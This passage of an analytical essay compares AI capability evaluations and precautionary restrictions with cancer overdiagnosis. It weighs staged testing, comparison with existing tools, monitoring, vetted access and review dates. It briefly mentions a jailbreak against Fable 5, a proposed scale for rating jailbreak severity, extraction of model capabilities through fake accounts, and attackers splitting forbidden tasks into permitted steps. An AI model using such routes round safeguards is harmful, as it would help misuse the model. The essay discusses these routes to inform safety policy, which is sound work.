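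Restrictions can be lifted later, which is an advantage over surgery. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, and in August 2026 it loosened Fable 5's biology filter. But precautionary designations can become routine. OpenAI gave the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family the same "High" designation in biology as ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence, and in February 2026 it was still treating its new models this way. That may well have been right, since the newer models were more capable. But a company that restricts each model because it can't rule out a danger may never be forced to find out whether the danger exists. It also can't give back what users lost in the meantime, or undo a break-in through a flaw that a defender missed because the model was restricted.

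### Can precaution justify restricting anything?

If a large enough disaster can justify restriction even when it is very unlikely, someone can defend almost any restriction by imagining a worse disaster. If the harm in the first example were $100 trillion, the break-even chance would fall to 1 in 250,000. No evaluation could show that the risk was lower than that. A determined critic could describe how a model's ability to teach chemistry, or even to translate, could lead to such a disaster.

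Research on AI thresholds doesn't appear to address this objection directly, but the decision rule partly answers it. People can already get translations from many other sources. If restricting a model's translations would prevent only one ten-thousandth of the harm, the break-even chance is again 1 in 50, even with $100 trillion at stake.

An estimate that includes unlikely disasters from allowing a capability should also include those from restricting it. Suppose there is a 1-in-2,000 chance that restricting a biology model would delay a vaccine that could prevent a trillion-dollar epidemic. This adds $500 million to the expected cost of the restriction, which brings the total in the original example to $700 million and raises the break-even chance from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 700. The same reasoning applies to restricting a hacking ability that defenders need.

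These answers work less well for a new and powerful ability with no substitutes, where people can only guess at the probabilities on both sides. "We cannot rule it out" is a weak argument by itself, because it applies equally to a risk of one in ten and a risk of one in a billion. It becomes stronger if the developer can describe how the harm would happen and why the restriction would stop it, as OpenAI partly did by deriving its cyber tests from past attacks. *The Singapore Consensus* calls for better quantitative risk assessment for AI, partly to reduce the need for large safety margins. Without such assessment, a rough guess can justify a narrow restriction that does little harm, but a restriction that would do more harm needs much better evidence.

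### The dangers that tests may miss

Some critics think AI companies have the opposite problem and underestimate their models' capabilities. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues that this happens because the companies test their models poorly. For example, a company may leave out tools a real user would have, or allow the model only one attempt.

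Several of Stein-Perlman's examples involve large differences between scores. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for one of its models on a set of research tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the two scores weren't directly comparable, but he suspects Anthropic's methods were worse.

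He also complains that companies rarely explain why a result shows that a model is safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests, yet OpenAI said the model fell short of the "High" threshold and didn't say what score would have changed its mind. The same omission is a problem for precautionary restrictions, because outsiders can't tell what result should lead a company to lift a restriction if it hasn't said what result would lead it to impose one.

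Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples of poor testing because companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples also date from 2025 or earlier. In a comment on the post, he doubted that test results would affect companies' decisions much. OpenAI paused some Astra work in August 2026, which is evidence that they can when a result is alarming enough. Another commenter argued that benchmarks overstate how useful models are in real work, which would make low scores less worrying.

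Missed dangers and overdiagnosis can easily occur together. A company might test one model badly and overlook a dangerous ability, and restrict another model for an ability nobody would have misused. The Meta case shows why better testing alone wouldn't settle the matter. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta was wrong to think its tests had ruled out dangerous cyber abilities, but the model didn't have them anyway.

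Better tests would find more harmful abilities and more harmless ones, just as a more sensitive cancer test finds more of both kinds of cancer. In the first example, finding and restricting one harmful ability prevents $500 billion of damage, while restricting a harmless one costs $200 million. At those figures, better tests would be worth it even if they found 2,000 harmless abilities for every harmful one.

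## How could evaluations flag fewer harmless capabilities without missing dangerous ones?

More sensitive tests find more harmless tumours along with the dangerous ones, so cancer doctors have looked for other ways to reduce overdiagnosis. After a 2012 US National Cancer Institute meeting on the problem, a group of participants published *Addressing overdiagnosis and overtreatment in cancer* (Esserman, Thompson and colleagues, 2014), which proposed the five remedies in the table. The AI counterparts are inferences.

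| Remedy in medicine | AI counterpart | Error it reduces | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold for a biopsy | Higher capability threshold | Overdefinition | Missing a dangerous ability just below the threshold |
| Screening only people at high risk | Testing only models likely to have the ability | False positives and overdetection | Missing an ability nobody expected |
| Second test before a biopsy | Realistic test before a costly restriction | False positives, and abilities that add nothing to existing tools | Wrongly clearing a model at the second test |
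| Milder names for low-risk tumours | Labels that state only what the test found | Overtreatment | Too little protection |
| Active surveillance | Releasing the ability and watching for misuse | Overtreatment | Harm that comes before anyone reacts |

### Higher thresholds and fewer tests

Most of the abnormalities that radiologists send for biopsy are benign. Esserman and colleagues describe a large American trial of CT scans for lung cancer, in which 39% of people scanned had at least one positive result and 96% of the positives were false. A nodule smaller than a centimetre had a 1.5% chance of being cancer. When a nodule is too small to assess, doctors usually do one more scan and then dismiss it as benign.

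An AI developer could likewise require a higher score before it restricts a model. This works better the more closely the score tracks the danger. Suppose 100 models score high enough to be restricted, and ten of them would cause serious harm. If the dangerous models tend to score highest, raising the threshold might clear 50 of the harmless models and only one of the dangerous ones. If the score is unrelated to the danger, a threshold that clears 50 harmless models would also clear about five or six dangerous ones.

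Even the better of these outcomes could cost more than it saves. At the costs in the earlier invented example, clearing 50 harmless models would save $10 billion, while missing one dangerous model would lose $500 billion. Raising the threshold would then be worthwhile only if it cleared about 2,500 harmless models for every dangerous one it missed. Raising a threshold that any textbook would pass is much easier to justify, because capabilities below the new threshold would add nothing to what people could already do.

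Doctors can also limit who gets tested. In one trial, CT screening reduced deaths from lung cancer by 20% compared with chest X-rays, but researchers saw this benefit only in high-risk people at hospitals with cancer expertise. A US task force therefore recommended CT screening only for the people at highest risk. Limiting screening this way doesn't eliminate overdiagnosis. One analysis of the trial estimated that a lung cancer found by CT had an 18.5% chance of being an overdiagnosis, with a 95% interval from 5.4% to 30.6%.

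Anthropic made a similar selection in June 2026, when it promised the US government expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Excluding models that only match existing ones saves effort, but it could miss a small model with one unusual skill, or an ordinary model that becomes dangerous when someone connects it to new tools.

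The case for testing less is weaker in AI than in medicine. Repeated prostate biopsies expose men to a growing risk of sepsis, whereas asking a model more questions normally harms no one. Most of the harm from an overdiagnosed capability comes from how people respond to the result, so a developer can test widely as long as it doesn't restrict a model after every positive result.

### A cheap test, then a realistic one

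Screening for prostate cancer often starts with a blood test for a protein called PSA. Esserman and colleagues suggest that men with a raised PSA have an MRI scan next, which can reduce the number of biopsies. They add that learning when not to do a biopsy is more cost-effective than adding another expensive test.

An AI developer could follow the same order, starting with an inexpensive test, such as a set of hard questions, on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and has good software tools. If the model clearly failed, the developer could release it without extra safeguards for that ability. If the model passed, the developer would run a more realistic test, such as an attack on a practice network or an uplift study in a laboratory. It would impose a burdensome, lasting restriction only if the second test also failed to rule out the danger.

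Luca Righetti argued in 2024 that failing an easy test suggests a model is safe, while passing it leaves the danger unclear, which supports this order. At the time, the best models did as well as biology PhD students on difficult questions, but much worse than PhD researchers at working out why an experiment had failed, so evaluators could still use this harder test to clear them. Righetti warned that models might match experts on every existing test as soon as 2025 or 2026, while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures.

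Much of this has happened. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed most expert virologists on questions about failed experiments, so a written biology test can probably no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in a leading model. Researchers have also run a laboratory trial much like the one Righetti wanted, though only with models from mid-2025. A model's failure on an easy test is reassuring only if the testers ran the test well. Meta's testers did not do so in the cyber tests that others repeated.

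The second test can also miss dangerous models. If the first test catches 95% of them and the second, more realistic test catches 80% of those, the two together catch only 76%. If a developer instead used a small uplift trial like Hong and colleagues' as its second test and cleared every model that showed no statistically significant effect, the trial would catch only about a third of the models that doubled novices' odds of success.

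A safer rule would clear a model only if the trial ruled out any improvement above a limit set in advance. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, the mid-2025 models would not have passed, because Hong and colleagues could not rule out an effect that large. A developer that wanted a clear answer would have to pay for a larger trial.

A realistic study can take months, and the developer has to decide what to do in the meantime. Moynihan and colleagues accept that some overtreatment may be warranted, such as giving antibiotics early when a patient might have bacterial meningitis. A developer could similarly restrict a model while the study runs, then lift the restriction if the study finds no danger. This fails if nobody finishes the study, or if a stronger model has replaced the old one by the time the results arrive.

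In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 with automated evaluations, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but fell short of the next risk tier, so it kept the existing safeguards. A tabletop exercise is more realistic than a list of questions, but it can't show whether someone could do the work in a laboratory.

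Even a perfect uplift study would leave some overdiagnosis. In the pump controller example, only a study of the plants could show that the ability was harmless.

### Comparing a model with existing tools

Evaluators can often learn a lot by giving the same task to older models and to people with a search engine. If they do as well as the new model, it adds little to what people can already do.

In June 2026, after the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a scale that has four criteria and begins with this comparison. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to help developers and governments agree on how serious a jailbreak is.

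| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak can significantly speed up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

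Anthropic says weaker models could do everything that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, so the researchers' jailbreak would score low on capability gain. The scale rates jailbreaks, not models, but evaluators could apply its first criterion to any capability. Anthropic has already made a similar claim about Fable 5's biology skills, explaining "significant uplift" to a malicious actor as capabilities the actor "could not find anywhere else".

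Comparing each new model with the tools people already have should reduce overdiagnosis, but it can miss a danger that grows in small steps. Suppose each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the model before. Each gain looks minor, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6. Evaluators could avoid this by comparing every model with the tools of a fixed year, but they would keep treating an ability as new long after everyone had it. They probably need both comparisons, the first to show what restricting the latest model would achieve and the second to show how far the danger has grown.

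The result also depends on how much help the testers give the older model. If they tell it which file contains the flaw, it may look as capable as a model that found the flaw without help.

### Milder names

Many patients assume that anything called cancer will spread and kill them, and many doctors advise them on that assumption. Esserman and colleagues propose dropping the word "cancer" for tumours that are very unlikely to progress and calling them "indolent lesions of epithelial origin", or IDLE, instead.

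Medicine has given low-risk findings milder names before. In 1998 the World Health Organization removed the word "carcinoma" from the name of the lowest grade of bladder tumour, because these tumours almost never invade or progress. Esserman and colleagues also report that after doctors began to classify certain abnormal cervical cells as a low-grade lesion rather than a malignancy, they did far fewer procedures and diagnosed no more cancers. This is encouraging, but the paper gives no figures for it, and other changes in practice could have contributed.

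An AI developer could report that a model "matches virologists on written questions" and not call it dangerous until a better test supports that claim. It could also use separate labels for "has reached the threshold" and "might have reached it". OpenAI's "High" designation has sometimes covered both. Separate labels would let outsiders see which restrictions followed a finding that a model had reached the threshold.

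Giving a milder name to capabilities that look low-risk wouldn't change much by itself, because companies' policies tie safeguards to risk levels. It might affect how the public or a government reacts, though nobody appears to have tested this. A milder name could also hide a real danger, and a company that wants to sell its model has a reason to choose one. Before some bladder tumours were renamed, doctors had seen that they rarely progressed. AI developers have no comparable record of what happens to capabilities that look low-risk.

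### Watching small thyroid cancers

Active surveillance means checking a low-risk tumour regularly and operating only if needed. Kuma Hospital in Kobe, Japan, began offering it in 1993 to adults whose thyroid cancers were no larger than a centimetre and showed no sign of spreading. Patients have an ultrasound scan once or twice a year. The hospital recommends surgery if two scans in a row show that the tumour has grown by at least 3 millimetres, or if cancer appears in the lymph nodes.

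*Long-Term Outcomes of Active Surveillance and Immediate Surgery for Adult Patients* (Miyauchi, Ito and colleagues, 2023) compared patients under surveillance with others who had surgery within a year of diagnosis.

| Outcome | Surveillance | Immediate surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,222 | 2,424 |
| Deaths from thyroid cancer | 0 | 0 |
| Patients whose cancer spread to distant organs | 1 | 1 |
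| New or returning cancer in the lymph nodes within ten years | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Patients who had at least one operation | 12.2% | 100% |
| Median follow-up | 7.3 years | 11.9 years |

Tumours grew by at least 3 millimetres in 4.7% of the surveillance patients within ten years, and in 6.6% within twenty. Of the 394 who had surgery, only 94 (about 3% of everyone under surveillance) did so because the disease had progressed. Most of the others had surgery because they or their doctors preferred it, or because they had another condition that needed an operation.

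The patients were not randomised, and those under surveillance were older and had slightly smaller tumours. *Thyroid-Stimulating Hormone, Age, and Tumor Size are Risk Factors for Progression*, another study from Kuma Hospital, found that growth was more likely in patients under 40 and in tumours of 9 millimetres or more, so the surveillance group probably had a lower risk to begin with. The hospital also lost touch with 26% of that group, compared with 14% of the surgery group. Anyone who started surveillance but had surgery within a year would have counted as an immediate surgery patient, which could hide some early failures of surveillance. Still, if waiting were very dangerous, at least a few deaths from thyroid cancer should have appeared among more than 3,000 patients.

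*Conservative management of low-risk papillary thyroid carcinoma*, a review, describes 284 American patients with tumours of up to 1.5 centimetres. An estimated 12.1% had tumours that grew by 3 millimetres within five years, compared with 3.0% at Kuma Hospital. The larger tumours in the American group may explain some of this difference.

Surveillance also needs a sensible trigger for treatment. *Kinetic Analysis of Growth Activity in Enlarging Papillary Thyroid Microcarcinomas* followed 824 patients. Within ten years, about 13% of tumours grew by at least 3 millimetres, but about 45% grew in volume by at least 50%. A round tumour 7 millimetres across gains about 50% in volume when it widens by only one millimetre. If doctors operated at the first 50% increase in volume, nearly half of the patients would have surgery within ten years, far more than with a 3-millimetre trigger.

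### When a developer could watch and wait

If it is unclear whether a capability is dangerous, a developer could release it without strict safeguards, watch for misuse, and restrict it if an agreed warning sign appeared. This would avoid restricting capabilities that nobody misuses. But the warning sign has to appear early enough, and restricting the capability still has to work at that point.

Suppose serious harm follows the first visible sign of misuse by four weeks, and the developer needs one week to respond, so it must notice the sign within three weeks. If it checks every 26 weeks, it has about a 12% chance of doing so. In general, with *w* weeks of warning, *r* weeks to respond and a check every *k* weeks, the chance is *(w − r) / k*, capped at 100%. Weekly checks would catch every case in this example if the sign were unmistakable.

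Doctors usually have years to react to a small thyroid cancer. A developer may get some warning of serious hacking, since minor attacks are common and a new kind might turn up in small crimes before anyone used it on a hospital. The developer might get no warning of a biological attack, because the first clear evidence of misuse could be an outbreak.

A restriction may also come too late if others have already copied the capability. Anthropic describes "distillation", in which people extract a model's capabilities, often through thousands of fake accounts, and may then release them without adequate safeguards. Watching helps even less once a developer has published the model's weights.

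How well monitoring works depends on who can see the data. Anthropic's newer system leaves the data in the customer's storage, and by default the customer does any human review. This gives businesses more privacy, but if the misuse comes from the customer's management, the people reviewing an alarm may be the ones who caused it.

Active surveillance therefore suits abilities that would do limited harm at first, in models the developer still controls. It is a poor choice for an ability whose first misuse could be catastrophic.

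### Restricting some uses or some people

Between merely watching an ability and withdrawing it from everyone, a developer has a third option, which is to restrict only the riskiest uses. This reduces overtreatment even if the original finding was an overdiagnosis. For example, when Anthropic let the public use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, it kept its restrictions on scanning compiled programs. That seems reasonable, since defenders usually have their own software's source code and attackers often don't. But a lot of important software is open source, so attackers can read that code too. They may also break a forbidden task into permitted steps.

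Verified access restricts an ability according to who is using it. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals safeguards designed for biology research and development, while safeguards in other areas stay in place. Its Cyber Verification Program does something similar for security teams. By November 2026, Anthropic was taking applications for Mythos 5.2 through both.

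OpenAI has comparable programmes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial purposes. For security work, it offers Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu describes this as similar to Anthropic's cyber programme in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Liu enrolled in the OpenAI programme, but one user's account can't show how well either company tells defenders from attackers.

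Suppose 10,000 biologists want access to a restricted AI capability and ten of them intend harm. If vetting admits 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones, 8,991 honest biologists and one malicious one get access, while 999 honest biologists remain blocked. Vetting avoids most of the safeguard false positives that blocking everyone would cause, but whether it is acceptable depends on how much damage one person could do.

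Vetting probably works best against amateurs, who lack credentials. A state weapons programme may be able to apply through a real research institute, and a criminal may steal an honest researcher's account. Vetting is therefore weakest against people who already have the equipment and skill to use the ability. Monitoring can catch some of them, which is a good reason to monitor vetted users too.

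### Review dates

Esserman and colleagues complain that cancer screening has no negative feedback loop. Doctors fear a malpractice claim if they do too little, but they rarely find out that a treatment was unnecessary. Similarly, an AI company can expect blame if it fails to restrict a dangerous model, but it is unlikely to learn that a restriction achieved nothing.

A fixed review date would at least force someone to ask whether a restriction is still needed. OpenAI set one for GPT-2 when it promised to reconsider its release strategy after six months. Anthropic has loosened Fable's safeguards several times, but it doesn't appear to have committed to dates for doing so.

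Reviewing many restrictions every six months would be sensible, since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to seven months. Some events should trigger an earlier review, such as the release of an open model with the restricted ability or a new tool that makes the ability more useful to attackers. Reviewers should be free to tighten a restriction as well as loosen it.

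The developer also has to decide in advance what happens if the review is inconclusive. If the restriction lapses, a dangerous ability may become available because nobody finished a study in time. If it continues, a harmless ability may stay restricted for years. When the restriction is meant to prevent a catastrophe, it makes sense to keep it but require the developer to publish its reasons and set another review date. A restriction meant to prevent smaller, reversible harm could lapse unless someone makes a case for keeping it.

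Six months without incidents would prove little by itself, so the developer should also repeat the comparison with existing tools and check whether a narrower filter would now work as well.

The reviewers' independence matters too. Moynihan and colleagues cite a study of panels that changed the definitions of common diseases. Where the panels published disclosures, about 75% of members had multiple financial ties to drug companies active in the field. Moynihan and colleagues want future panels to be free of financial and reputational conflicts, and to examine the harms of a new definition as well as its benefits. An AI company reviewing its own restriction has both kinds of conflict, since keeping the restriction may reduce sales and admitting it was unnecessary may hurt the company's reputation. An outside reviewer would need access to the model, the test results and the record of blocked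 requests to judge independently.
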